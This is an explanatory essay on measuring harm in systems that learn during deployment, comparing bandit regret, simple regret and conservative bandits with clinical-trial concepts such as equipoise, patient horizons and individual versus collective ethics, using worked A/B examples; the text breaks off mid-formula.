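# Is regret the right measure for AI systems that learn while deployed?

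## What regret measures and how trials count harm

An online-learning system changes its behaviour in response to outcomes it observes while in use. Websites use simple ones to decide which advertisement or page layout the next visitor sees. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Any such system treats some people worse than it will treat others later. It starts with no data on which action works best and gets the data by trying actions on whoever arrives, so the early arrivals bear most of the harm.

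Medicine has had the same difficulty for much longer. Doctors who compare two treatments must usually give somebody the worse one, and since the 1930s statisticians, doctors and philosophers have argued over who that should be and when the comparison should end. Learning theorists settled on a single measure of the resulting loss, called regret, while trial designers kept several measures. Most of these assess whether the study reaches the right answer, and trial designers pay much less attention to how the participants fare.

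### The regret formula

A system's options are the actions or treatments it can choose. The technical literature calls them "arms", after an imagined slot machine with several levers, each with its own unknown payout rate. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn about it and not because it currently looks best.

Take two options. Option A succeeds for 60% of people and option B for 50%, and 1,000 people arrive one after another. Nobody knows the two rates in advance. If everyone got A, the expected number of successes would be 600. Regret is the total expected shortfall from that figure, over everyone served during learning:

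R(n) = Σ (μ* − E[μ(t)]), summed over the people t = 1, 2, …, n

Here μ* is the mean outcome of the best option, μ(t) is the mean outcome of the option that person t gets, and E is the average over chance. Only people who get B add to the sum, 0.1 each, so regret equals the gap between the options multiplied by the expected number of people who get the worse one. An equal split gives B to 500 people, so its regret is 50 expected successes.

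Regret compares the system's choices with the option that is best on average, which may not be the one that did best in a particular trial. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this version "pseudo-regret" and prefer it because chance would otherwise dominate the result. Among 1,000 people who all get A, chance typically moves the number of successes by about 15 in either direction, which is more than the total regret of a good learning rule in this example. The formula uses the true success rates, so nobody can calculate a system's regret exactly from its records. A mathematician can prove a limit on it beforehand, a designer can simulate it for assumed rates, and an operator can estimate it afterwards with some error.

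### What a regret guarantee promises

A regret guarantee is a proved upper limit on R(n), usually stated as a rate of growth. Under an equal split, regret grows in proportion to the number of people, at 5 lost successes per 100, for as long as the split lasts. Learning theorists look for rules with "sublinear" regret, meaning that R(n) grows more slowly than n. The average loss per person, R(n)/n, then tends to zero as more people arrive.

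How slow can the growth be? Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that for fixed success rates the best achievable regret grows like the logarithm of n. Their theorem covers every rule that does reasonably well whatever the true rates are. The condition matters, because a rule that always picks A has no regret at all when A is better and loses on every person when B is. For rules that meet the condition, and for yes-or-no outcomes with two options, regret in the long run is at least

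(gap between the options) ÷ kl(worse rate, better rate) × ln n

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast outcomes with success rate p pile up evidence against the rate q. The harder it is to tell B's results from those of an option as good as A, the more people must get B before the system can set it aside with confidence. For rates of 50% and 60% the divergence is about 0.020, and the expression comes to roughly 4.9 ln n. It stands at 34 for 1,000 people and at only 68 for a million.

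Lai and Robbins also built rules that reach this rate. For an option that seems inferior, each rule computes the highest success rate that is still plausible given the data, and tries the option again only if that rate is at least as high as the current leader's estimated rate. With few observations, the plausible range is wide and the rule tries the option again. The range narrows as results come in.

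The theorem describes the limit as n grows without bound, so 34 is not necessarily the least that any system must lose on 1,000 people. For small groups, the formula can exceed the largest possible loss. At 100 people it gives 23 lost successes, although giving all 100 of them B would lose only 10. The effect is stronger when successes are rare. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) plots the logarithmic curve beside the simulated regret of a learning rule for six options, the best of which succeeds 5% of the time and the worst 0.5%. For those rates, the formula gives about 75 lost successes after 100 people, while assigning all 100 to the worst option would lose 4.5.

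Upper limits can be just as uninformative at this scale. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a logarithmic guarantee for a standard rule based on the same idea of plausible highest rates. With the example's numbers, and the rule's one adjustable setting at its most favourable value, the theorem guarantees that the system will lose no more than about 310 successes among 1,000 people. The largest possible loss is 100, so the guarantee is correct but adds no information. Someone who has to approve a system for a known number of people should therefore ask for the limit the theorem gives for that number, or for simulations, rather than accept a logarithmic guarantee as sufficient.

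The worst-case bound does not assume a fixed gap between the options' success rates. It is the smallest regret that a rule can guarantee when those rates are the least favourable for it. The logarithmic expression grows as the two options get closer, but choosing the worse of two close options loses little per person, so for a given n regret is largest at some intermediate gap. With K options, the worst-case bound is of the order of √(nK), as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report. For two options with yes-or-no outcomes, *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) gives the bound for large n as about 0.637 × √(n/4). That is about 10 lost successes for 1,000 people, or one per 100, and about 100 for 100,000 people, or one per 1,000.

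A very simple rule gets close to this. Kolnogorov and colleagues describe a procedure, due to W. Vogel, that alternates between the options until one leads by a set number of successes, then gives everyone else the leader. For 1,000 people the best threshold is a lead of just over 9, so in practice 10. Applied to A and B, the rule alternates for about 190 people on average, and a direct calculation puts its regret at roughly 11, against 50 for the equal split. It can beat the "long-run minimum" of 34 because the number of people is known in advance and the rule stops exploring for good. But in about one run in 60, B gets the lead of 10 by luck, everybody after that gets B, and the loss is around 90. The average regret of 11 includes these runs.

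So a good guarantee, under which average regret tends to zero, still allows a bad first month or a bad outcome for the millionth person. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proved that no rule can keep expected regret sublinear on every two-option problem and also put a finite cap, even one that holds only with high probability, on how many people get an option that is worse by more than some small margin. If a system gives up on B after finitely many tries, there is some chance that B was the better option and had an unlucky start, and then everyone who comes later gets the worse option. To avoid this, the system has to keep going back to B for ever, at longer and longer intervals. Dann and colleagues note that a rule with optimal regret could therefore give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

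### A shared origin in medicine

The problem dates from 1933, when William R. Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments while the evidence on them was still coming in. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, credit him with what seems to be the first adaptive trial design. The method now called Thompson sampling starts by treating every success rate as equally likely for each treatment. After each result it updates these probabilities, draws a success rate for each treatment at random according to them, and gives the next patient the treatment with the higher draw. A treatment that has done badly in many patients rarely gets the higher draw, while one with few results still gets it fairly often. Nobody proved a logarithmic regret bound for the method until 2012.

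The modern form of the problem comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), he imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who gets a dollar for every head and wants as many heads as possible from n tosses. He measured a strategy by its average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", which is regret divided by n. One natural strategy keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the long run it loses at most 17.2 cents per toss, compared with up to 50 cents for alternating between the coins. It helps much less when the two success rates are close. Used to choose between A and B, it would still lose about 44 successes per 1,000 people.

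Robbins then showed that the average loss can go to zero. Before play begins, the player reserves some tosses for exploring each coin, spacing them further apart as play goes on. On all remaining tosses, the player uses the coin with the better record so far. The reserved tosses never end, so each coin's record becomes reliable, but their share of all tosses shrinks to zero.

Robbins pointed out that the coin problem has no final decision, a feature that later disputes keep returning to. Nobody has to declare at the end which coin is better or estimate by how much, because only the total winnings count. A clinical trial, however, exists largely to produce such a declaration. Lai and Robbins still called sequential trials "a more worthy setting" for the problem than slot machines, and papers on the subject still use trials as their motivating example. Trial designers have made little use of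 the resulting methods, and Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, describe their uptake as virtually non-existent. They attribute this partly to the theory's focus on endless sequences of people, when patients are expensive to recruit and trials are small, and partly to the trouble the methods cause for the statistical analysis at the end.

Some learning theorists regard this as a failure that harms patients. Responding to a newspaper article about a cancer trial, the machine-learning researcher John Langford argued that regret in clinical trials is measured in deaths, so rules with low regret are especially important there. He preferred a trial that would start by giving the new treatment to a small pool of patients and expand to include everyone as the treatment proved superior. In the example, if "success" means survival, 50 patients die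 under the equal split who would have survived with the better option. A rule with a regret of 11 saves 39 of them, a benefit that the usual measures of a trial's statistical quality don't count.

The argument assumes that results arrive in time to be useful. Robertson and colleagues note that most work on adaptive assignment supposes that each patient's outcome is known before the next patient needs treatment. Kolnogorov and colleagues point out that if a treatment takes a week to show its effect, treating 1,000 patients one at a time would take almost twenty years. Treating patients in batches avoids much of this delay, but half of the first batch receives the worse option before any results are in, which matters if that option is far worse. A trial of a cancer drug judged by survival over several years may enroll everyone before there are many results to learn from.

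### The vocabulary of trials

Randomisation means assigning people to options by chance. Robertson and colleagues give the standard reasons for doing this, which are that it makes the groups comparable, limits selection bias and provides the basis for the statistical analysis. If doctors chose, they might give the new treatment to the sickest patients or to the fittest, and the results would then reflect the patients as much as the treatment. Trial organisers also hide upcoming assignments from the people who enrol patients. The James Lind Library documents how this precaution developed through the British Medical Research Council's trials of the 1930s and 1940s. Equal randomisation gives every option the same probability throughout the trial. Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the probabilities towards the options that have done better so far, as in a much-disputed 1980s trial of ECMO,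 a form of life support, in newborn babies.

A trial meant to settle a question is designed mainly around its type I error rate and its power. A type I error is concluding that an option is better when it is not, and trials that seek to confirm a treatment's benefit normally limit its probability to 5% or 2.5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. The equal split, with 500 people on each of A and B, loses 50 successes. In return, it gives a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level a power of about 89%, which is the chance of showing, to a standard that other people will accept, that A is better.

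Regret and the type I error rate measure almost entirely different things. Suppose that A and B are equally good. Every assignment then has zero regret, and so does any conclusion that people draw from the results, including the false one that A is better and worth ten times the price. The type I error rate is the probability of wrongly finding a difference in this situation. Neither this rate nor the type II error rate depends on whether the lost successes are headaches or deaths. Trial statisticians do have a measure equivalent to regret, the expected number of successes among participants (550 under the equal split, against a possible 600). Robertson and colleagues find it odd that studies of adaptive designs report such figures less often than error rates, given that better treatment of participants is the usual reason for adapting.

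An interim analysis is a planned look at the results before a study ends. The planning is essential for a reason Robbins gave in the same paper as the coin problem. A strict test might give a false positive only once in a thousand studies if the experimenter fixes the number of observations beforehand. But if the experimenter repeats the test after every observation, stops at the first positive result, and can otherwise keep sampling indefinitely, a false positive is certain eventually, however strict the test. Robbins added that this can happen without dishonesty, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. An online-learning system checks its results after every person or batch, so an operator who waits for a favorable result before announcing that one option has won has the same problem.

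Research ethics has relied on equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, to decide when a patient's treatment may be chosen by chance. Error rates do not settle that question. Freedman (1987) argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that the usual understanding of equipoise made trials almost impossible. If it means that the evidence for the two treatments balances exactly, a hunch or the first pair of patients with different results would upset it. Freedman called this "theoretical equipoise" and proposed replacing it with clinical equipoise, which is unresolved disagreement in the expert community about which treatment is better. A doctor with a firm preference can still take part if they recognise that responsible and competent colleagues prefer the other treatment. For a trial to be ethical, Freedman required that clinical equipoise exist at the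 start and that the design make it reasonable to expect a successful trial to end the disagreement. A study too small to convince anyone fails the second condition, so it is ethically as well as statistically inadequate.

Freedman defends this by treating medicine as a social practice. In his view, a doctor's licence certifies knowledge that the profession has tested, and a private guess, even a strong one, creates no duty to act on it. But Rid and Miller hold that the equipoise requirement was a mistake from the start. Its defenders reply that the alternatives require more altruism from patients and compromise the duties of those who care for them.

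Regret and Freedman's standard can count harm differently part-way through a study. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people have been treated, 100 on each option, with 60 successes on A and 50 on B. Vogel's threshold rule would now give A to everyone who remains. But two equally good options would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. Under Freedman's test, the trial can continue if an open-minded clinician who knew these results could still favour B, and very likely some could. The trial therefore continues, and 400 of the remaining 800 patients get B. Measured against the true rates, which nobody yet knows, this adds 40 lost successes to the regret. By Freedman's standard, those 400 patients received good medicine, because the profession had no agreed reason to prefer A at the time.

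## Deciding whose losses count

Splitting 1,000 people equally between option A (60% success) and option B (50%) produces, on average, 50 fewer successes than giving everyone A. That figure covers only the people in the study. It leaves out those who later get A or B because of the results, and there may be far more of them. A designer can count losses among the people served during learning, those who come later, or both. The choice affects how long the system should explore, and it can reverse the ranking of two learning rules.

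### Simple regret

A designer who counts only the people who come later needs simple regret, which is the expected shortfall, per person, of the one option chosen when learning ends:

r(n) = μ* − E[μ(J)]

Here J is the option that the system or its operator picks after n people. For A and B, simple regret is the gap of 0.1 multiplied by the probability of picking B. If 100 people try each option and the one with the better record is picked, the probability of picking B is about 7.7%, so simple regret is 0.0077, or 77 lost successes for every 10,000 later people. With 500 people on each option, the loss is less than one success per 10,000.

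Trial statisticians have a measure similar to simple regret. In *Attitudes in clinical trials*, Armitage (1998) discusses "pragmatic" trials, which may be used to choose which of several treatments doctors should use in future. For these he recommends considering the "error of the third kind", the probability of choosing the wrong treatment when the treatments differ. Simple regret multiplies this probability by the size of the difference, so choosing the worse of two nearly equal treatments adds little to it.

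*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives two examples to show when each measure fits. In a trial for a severe disease, the test is also the patients' treatment, so the designer should minimise cumulative regret. A cosmetics company that measures how well several creams moisturise the skin can ignore the testers' losses and think only about the cream it will sell, because a slightly worse cream does a tester almost no harm. If one of the creams might cause a serious rash, the testers' losses would matter.

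### Why low regret slows the final choice

A rule with low cumulative regret gives the inferior options to few people, so it learns little about them. Bubeck and colleagues proved how much this can harm the final choice. Suppose that a rule keeps its regret below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the success rates are. Then for any three or more options with different success rates, all below 100%, there is some order of presenting them in which the rule's simple regret is at least

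(Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and D is a constant that depends on the success rates. The best achievable regret grows like ln n. With ε(n) = ln n, the expression becomes (Δ/2) × n^(−D), so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of the number of people. Under an equal split it falls exponentially, which is much faster in the long run.

The proof relies on the unlucky case in which the best and worst options have both failed every time so far. The system then can't tell them apart from the data, and it will probably recommend something else. If the best option really succeeds 60% of the time, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and 300 in a row practically never happen. An equal split would have tried the best option hundreds of times. But a low-regret rule with a decent alternative may have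 tried it a number of times that grows only like ln n, where n is the total number of trials, and the probability that all of those tries failed then shrinks only as a power of n.

Low cumulative regret still guarantees a fairly good final choice, so the conflict is milder than the theorem may suggest. If the system picks its final option at random, with probabilities proportional to how often it used each one, simple regret equals R(n)/n. Bubeck and colleagues found that, for small and moderate numbers of people, rules built for low cumulative regret can even choose better than an equal split of people among the options, because they use fewer observations on clearly bad ones.

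A designer can also adjust the balance between participants' losses and the losses of those who come later. One standard rule tries whichever option has the highest plausible success rate. Raising its setting, α, widens the range of rates that count as plausible. The main term in the upper limit on the rule's cumulative regret is proportional to α. If the operator ends by picking the most-used option, the upper limit on simple regret after n trials falls like 1/n² for α = 2 and like 1/n⁴ for α = 3, once n is large enough. Raising α from 2 to 3 therefore raises the limit on participants' losses by about half, but greatly lowers the limit for those who come later.

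### The patient horizon

In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed counting everybody. His model, which Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe’s Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, set out in full, starts from the patient horizon N, the number of people, inside and outside the study, whom its result will affect. The study gives each of two treatments to m people, and everyone else then gets the apparent winner. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, split the expected loss into two parts, which for a known gap and a fixed m come to

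loss = gap × [m + (N − 2m) × P(wrong choice)]

The first part is the loss in the study, where m people get the worse treatment. The second is the number of people left to treat multiplied by the chance that the final choice is wrong. The two add up to the cumulative regret over all N people, and Anscombe described his aim as minimising expected regret. The formula for regret can cover later patients if n includes them. Villar and Jacko observe that the bandit literature usually sets the horizon equal to the size of the trial, although the whole patient population may be more reasonable for clinical trials.

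For A and B, a normal approximation gives the chance of a wrong choice. With m people on each option, the difference between the two observed success rates averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.7/√m. B therefore has the higher observed rate with probability Φ(−√m/7), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At m = 100 this is 7.7%. The test loses 10 successes and the remaining 800 people lose 6 on average, for a total of 16, compared with 50 if all 1,000 people are split equally.

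Now suppose another 100,000 people will get the winner. After the short test, the expected loss among them is 766 successes, which brings the total to about 780. Testing 500 people per option loses an expected 50 successes in the study and 7 afterwards, or 57 in all. The table adds Vogel's threshold rule, with the required lead of 10 used earlier and with a lead of 20.

| Design | Chance of choosing B | Lost successes, first 1,000 people | Lost successes, next 100,000 | Total |
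|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people per option, then commit | 7.7% | 16 | 766 | 782 |
| 500 people per option, then commit | 0.07% | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Vogel's rule, lead of 10 | 1.7% | 11 | 170 | 181 |
| Vogel's rule, lead of 20 | 0.03% | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Requiring a lead of 10 is best for the first 1,000 people, but it does three times worse than the plain equal split when the next 100,000 also count. Doubling the required lead solves this problem but loses about nine more successes among the first 1,000. So a regret figure for a learning rule means little until the designer says how many people it covers.

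These calculations use the true gap, which the designer doesn't know. If the gap were certain to be 0.1, the best fixed test for 101,000 people would have about 480 people per option. The statistician Theodore Colton dealt with the uncertainty in 1963 by averaging over a range of possible gaps. Chernoff and Petkau report his solution for a designer who has no prior reason to favour either treatment:

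m = N ÷ (√(9 + 4Nσ₀²/σ²) + 3)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the gaps that the designer considers possible, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in outcome between one patient on each treatment. With σ₀ = 0.1 and σ = 0.7, the best test has about 80 people per option when N is 1,000 and about 1,080 when N is 101,000. The second figure is well above 480 because many of the possible gaps are smaller than 0.1 and take longer to detect.

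When the horizon N is large, the best test size grows like √N, so the test includes a shrinking share of all the people affected. Chernoff and Petkau also found that the total loss is proportional to N if the study splits everyone equally and never decides, grows like √N with the best test of fixed size, and grows only like (log N)² with the best rule for stopping as results come in. Anscombe's own stopping rule does nearly as well as that best rule.

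The model assumes that nobody outside the study gets either treatment until it ends. In practice, most patients keep getting the standard treatment during the study. Jobjörnsson and Christensen give the example of a one-year trial that compares a new treatment with the standard one in 1,000 patients, while a million others receive the standard. If the new treatment is better, each extra participant lengthens the trial enough that about 1,000 more people outside it get the worse treatment. When Jobjörnsson and Christensen included these outside patients in the model, the best design accepted the new treatment on weaker evidence.

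The horizon also affects how much proof a regulator should require. With no prior information, and for a trial that uses a small fraction of the horizon, the model's threshold for the one-sided p-value roughly equals that fraction. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the treatments were equally good. A trial of 100 patients for a rare disease with a horizon of 100,000 has a threshold of 0.001, and a trial of 1,000 patients for a disease with a horizon of 100 million has a threshold of 0.00001. The traditional requirement of two significant trials amounts to a threshold of about 0.0006 in both cases. According to Jobjörnsson and Christensen, a regulator who rejected the rare-disease drug at a p-value of, say, 0.0008 would be acting against public health.

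They also point out that the best design depends on who is designing. A public body might want the most health for everyone affected, whereas a company wants profit, which is seldom proportional to health. Similarly, the operator of an online-learning system may count only its own customers. Someone who approves the system should ask what N the operator assumed and who is in it.

### Exploration sampling

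Some designers deliberately ignore participants' losses. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) considers a government or charity that tests several versions of a programme in waves and then adopts one for everybody. It measures "policy regret", another name for simple regret. Kasy and Sautmann think ignoring participants' welfare is justified if there are few participants relative to the population of interest.

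That condition is weaker than it looks, because in the A/B example with 500 people per option, participants make up 1% of the people affected but bear 50 of the 57 lost successes. Simple regret also gives a designer no reason to end an experiment, since more data can only improve the final choice. A designer with the budget for 5,000 people per option would reduce simple regret almost to zero but lose 500 successes during the experiment.

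The method that Kasy and Sautmann propose, exploration sampling, modifies Thompson sampling. Before each wave, it computes for every option d the probability p(d), given the results so far, that this option is the best. Thompson sampling would give option d the share p(d) of the wave. Exploration sampling gives it

q(d) = S × p(d) × (1 − p(d))

where S is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If three options have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, their shares are about 48%, 38% and 14%. The formula takes people away from the leader and gives them to its closest rivals, since comparing these options is what the final decision depends on. No option ever gets more than half of a wave. With only two options, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the method reduces to an equal split. Its advantages appear with three or more.

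Kasy and Sautmann simulated exploration sampling with success rates from three published experiments in development economics. In one simulation, with about 1,000 participants in ten waves, exploration sampling lost 70 successes during the experiment, Thompson sampling lost 42 and an equal split lost 178. Among 100,000 later people, the expected losses were 80, 130 and 510 respectively. Both adaptive methods lost fewer successes than the equal split in both groups, so a designer with several options can sometimes improve the final choice without sacrificing participants. Compared with Thompson sampling, exploration sampling loses 28 or 29 more successes among participants and saves about one for every 2,000 later people, so it reduces total losses only if roughly 60,000 or more people will get the chosen option. In another of the simulated experiments, where the leading options were very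 close, the two methods made almost equally good final choices, so the extra losses among participants brought very little benefit to later people.

The field experiment began in India in June 2019. Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, wanted to find the best way to enrol rice farmers in one state. It tested six recruitment strategies, which combined an automated call at 10 am or 6:30 pm with no text message, a text an hour ahead or a text a day ahead. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered five questions. The experiment covered 10,000 phone numbers in 17 waves, which started every other day.

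The morning call with a text an hour ahead did best, with a success rate of 19.3%, and 3,931 farmers received it. Only 366 received the worst method, an evening call without a text, which succeeded 14.5% of the time. Overall, 18.04% of calls succeeded, against an estimated 17.15% under an equal split, a gain of about 89 completed calls. At the end, the probability that the top-scoring method was actually the best was only 75%. This uncertainty has little effect on simple regret, because the most likely alternatives had success rates of about 18%, so choosing one of them by mistake would have meant about one fewer completed call in every 80 attempted.

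Kasy and Sautmann also claimed in the published paper that, among all methods that end up giving half the participants the best option, none makes expected policy regret shrink at a faster exponential rate than exploration sampling. Ariu, Kato and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021), and Kasy and Sautmann withdrew the claim in *Correction regarding “Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice”* (2021).

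The proof did not account for rare bad runs. A method could behave perfectly except that, with probability 1/T in an experiment of T waves, it gives everyone the worst option. These bad runs become rarer as T grows, but they still count towards the method's average regret. Because the method may well choose the wrong option at the end of a bad run, that average cannot shrink exponentially. The known counterexample requires more than 10³⁴⁷ options, though Kasy and Sautmann presume that smaller ones exist. Their corrected theorem concerns the strength of the evidence within a single long experiment. Among methods that give half the participants the best option, none makes the remaining doubt about which option is best vanish at a faster exponential rate than theirs. The simulations and the Indian results don't depend on the withdrawn claim.

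### Individual and collective ethics

When the designer counts everybody's losses, the best plan can still spread them very unevenly. With 500 people per option and 100,000 to follow, participants lose 5 successes per 100 people and later people lose 7 per 100,000. Medical ethicists have long disputed whether this is acceptable. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) traces the terms of the dispute to Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz. They define a design as following collective ethics if it maximises the total benefit of the group, and individual ethics if it maximises each person's benefit at the moment of treatment.

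Some writers use "individual ethics" more loosely to mean the interests of current participants as opposed to those of future patients. Sim rejects this usage because it merely sets a small group against a large one. This matters for regret because regret is summed over people. A low-regret rule gives some people an option that looks worse so that others will do better, and it still follows collective ethics even when the only people it counts are participants. Sim makes the same argument about response-adaptive randomisation, which supporters often present as a concession to the individual. The statistician Richard Royall drew the strict conclusion that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce a patient's chance of getting treatment B already has enough to give that patient treatment A for certain.

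The best argument for individual ethics is that benefits to one person do not compensate another. Patients go to a doctor to get better, and someone who gets B so that the profession can learn receives none of the later gain. Anscombe's formula adds up everyone's results as if they belonged to one person. It puts no limit on what a participant may lose, and with a large enough N, a tiny improvement in everyone else's care would outweigh serious harm to thousands of participants. Critics have often raised this objection, as Jobjörnsson and Christensen acknowledge, and later versions of the model address it. One adds an explicit ethical cost, and another limits the trial to less than a fixed fraction of the horizon.

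Later patients are individuals too, though, and individual ethics serves most of them badly. Applied strictly, it gives each person whichever option has the better record so far. If one person tries A and fails while another tries B and succeeds, which happens 20% of the time, A's success rate is zero and B's can never fall to zero. Everyone who follows therefore gets B, the worse option. This case alone accounts for an expected loss of about 20 successes among 1,000 people and about 2,000 among 101,000. Somebody who did not know their place in the queue of 101,000 would face an expected loss of at least 2 successes per 100 people under this rule and about 0.06 per 100 under the test with 500 people per option, so they would choose the test out of self-interest alone.

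Real participants know roughly where they are in the queue, so this argument can show that a policy is reasonable, but not that a particular patient must accept a loss under it. In reply to a related complaint, the statistician Christopher Palmer said that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when someone falls ill, whereas the investigator designs the trial and has to justify how it distributes the benefits. Sim nevertheless concludes that trials exist to reach conclusions about groups, and that it is a mistake to put individual ethics first in them.

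The two positions are closest when participants lose little, know what they are agreeing to and will benefit from the result themselves. They also move closer under clinical equipoise, when experts disagree about which option is better and so cannot tell a participant which one is against their interest. Online-learning systems vary widely in these respects. Someone who uses a coding assistant every day may suffer from a poor version this week but benefit from the improved one for months. A person who asks a medical chatbot about chest pain may never return, in which case later improvements would not make up for a bad answer.

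### When no final choice is made

Anscombe's study ends at some point, and everybody else then gets the winner. A system such as Cursor's coding model, which gets a new version as often as every five hours, never reaches that point. The formal set-up of Bubeck and colleagues can still accommodate such a system, because it requires a recommendation after every observation and lets the process end at any time without warning. An operator could therefore estimate simple regret at each release, as the loss per person if learning stopped there. But if everyone affected is a user of the system, cumulative regret over the whole horizon already includes their losses. Simple regret matters separately when somebody uses the result outside the learning process, for instance by freezing the model or copying its behaviour into another product.

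Setting N to the number of people served before the next update makes it too small if what the system has learned carries over to later versions. Jobjörnsson and Christensen offer a better definition for trials, in which the horizon ends when a new treatment makes both A and B obsolete. For an online-learning system, the horizon would end when the operator drops both options, or when the model or its users have changed so much that the old results no longer apply. If 1,000 people use the system between updates and the comparison between A and B becomes useless at the next update, N is 1,000 and a test of 100 people per option is about right. If the comparison remains valid for 101 updates, which is three weeks at one update every five hours, N is 101,000 and the same test is far too small.

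Nobody knows this lifetime in advance, so Jobjörnsson and Christensen also treat N as random. If the options are equally likely to become obsolete at any moment, each future person's weight is the probability that the choice will still matter by then. With an average lifetime of 50,000 people, the 50,000th person counts for 37% as much as the first. Another version suits options that tend to last longer the longer they have lasted. Both versions assume that the lifetime does not depend on how much better one option is. Jobjörnsson and Christensen question this assumption themselves, since a greatly superior treatment may be harder to replace.

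Even a rough estimate of the lifetime can be enough to choose the size of the test, because one possible mistake loses far more successes than the other. If A and B turn out to matter for only 1,000 people, testing 500 per option instead of 100 loses 34 successes. If they matter for 100,000 more, testing only 100 per option loses about 725. For this gap, the longer test has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of the longer lifetime is above about 4.5%.

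## Choosing what to compare the system with

Regret measures a system's losses against a comparator, which is the best policy the system could choose. A patient or a regulator may care more about a different comparator, such as the treatment people would get without the system. Changing the comparator can reverse a conclusion about whether the system performs well.

This example uses options A (60% success) and B (50%) again, with 1,000 people, and adds usual care, the treatment people get without the system. The table compares three designs when usual care succeeds for 55% of people and when it succeeds for 70%.

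| Design | Expected successes | Against always A (regret) | Against usual care at 55% | Against usual care at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 550 | 50 lost | no difference | 150 lost |
| Vogel's rule, lead of 10 | 589 | 11 lost | 39 gained | 111 lost |
| Always A | 600 | none lost | 50 gained | 100 lost |

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients either treatment A, which succeeds for 60%, or treatment B, which succeeds for 50%. Splitting the patients equally has a regret of 50. If usual care succeeds for 55%, as it would if half of all doctors already gave A and the other half gave B, the equal split matches usual care on average. If usual care succeeds for 70% and the designer left it out of the options, a system that always picks A has zero regret but averages 100 fewer successes than usual care. *The ethics of clinical trials* describes a trial treatment that turns out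 worse than the standard treatment available outside the trial as especially problematic, because patients should receive the best proven care whenever feasible.

The simplest fix is to include usual care as one of the options, which raises the regret of always choosing A to 100. But this still doesn't limit how much people lose, compared with usual care, while the system learns. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) call regret "silent about the baseline" in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*. Under a worst-case guarantee, the loss compared with usual care can grow like the square root of the number of people, even if usual care is already close to the best option.

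A comparator can also be too demanding. One that knew in advance how each person would respond could give everyone an option that works for them, if there is one. If responses to A and B are independent, this would succeed for 80% of people, so a system that always picks A would have 20 fewer successes per 100 people, however long it ran. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a system that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. A good system's average regret tends to zero against a comparator that knows the underlying rate, is zero from the start against one with no extra knowledge, and never vanishes against one that knows every future outcome. A claim that regret vanishes therefore means little unless the designer says what the comparator knows.

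### Keeping the total close to usual care

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website by trying new content but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They turn this into a constraint that must hold after every person t:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the success rate of usual care and α is the fraction of it the operator is willing to lose. The safety budget is the left side minus the right. With usual care at 55% and α at 10%, the floor is 49.5 successes per 100 people, and each person who gets usual care adds 0.055 to the budget. An untested option might never work, so trying it once could use up 0.495. The system therefore has to give usual care to nine people before it can try something new on the tenth.

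Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats this check for every person. It picks the option with the highest plausible success rate, then works out whether the total would stay above the floor if every new option, including this one, had its lowest plausible rate. If so, the person gets that option. Otherwise they get usual care, which builds up the budget.

This makes the system slow to start. With the simplest confidence limits that Wu and colleagues suggest, and a 5% chance of error, the lowest plausible success rate for A stays at zero until about 100 people have received it. Among the first 1,000 people, about 900 get usual care and 100 get A or B. The regret is about 50, the same as under an equal split, but the system collects a tenth as much evidence about A and B. In return, the operator is protected if A or B turns out to be much worse than usual care. If B succeeded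 for only 10% of people, the equal split would produce 200 fewer successes than usual care, while Conservative UCB would lose fewer than 10. Tighter confidence limits, which are available for yes-or-no outcomes, would shorten the slow phase.

Wu and colleagues also compare this with a cruder plan, BudgetFirst, which gives everyone usual care until the budget covers the largest loss that the learning rule could later cause. Its worst-case regret is the ordinary amount multiplied by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 18 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term, of the order of

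K × L ÷ (α × μ₀)

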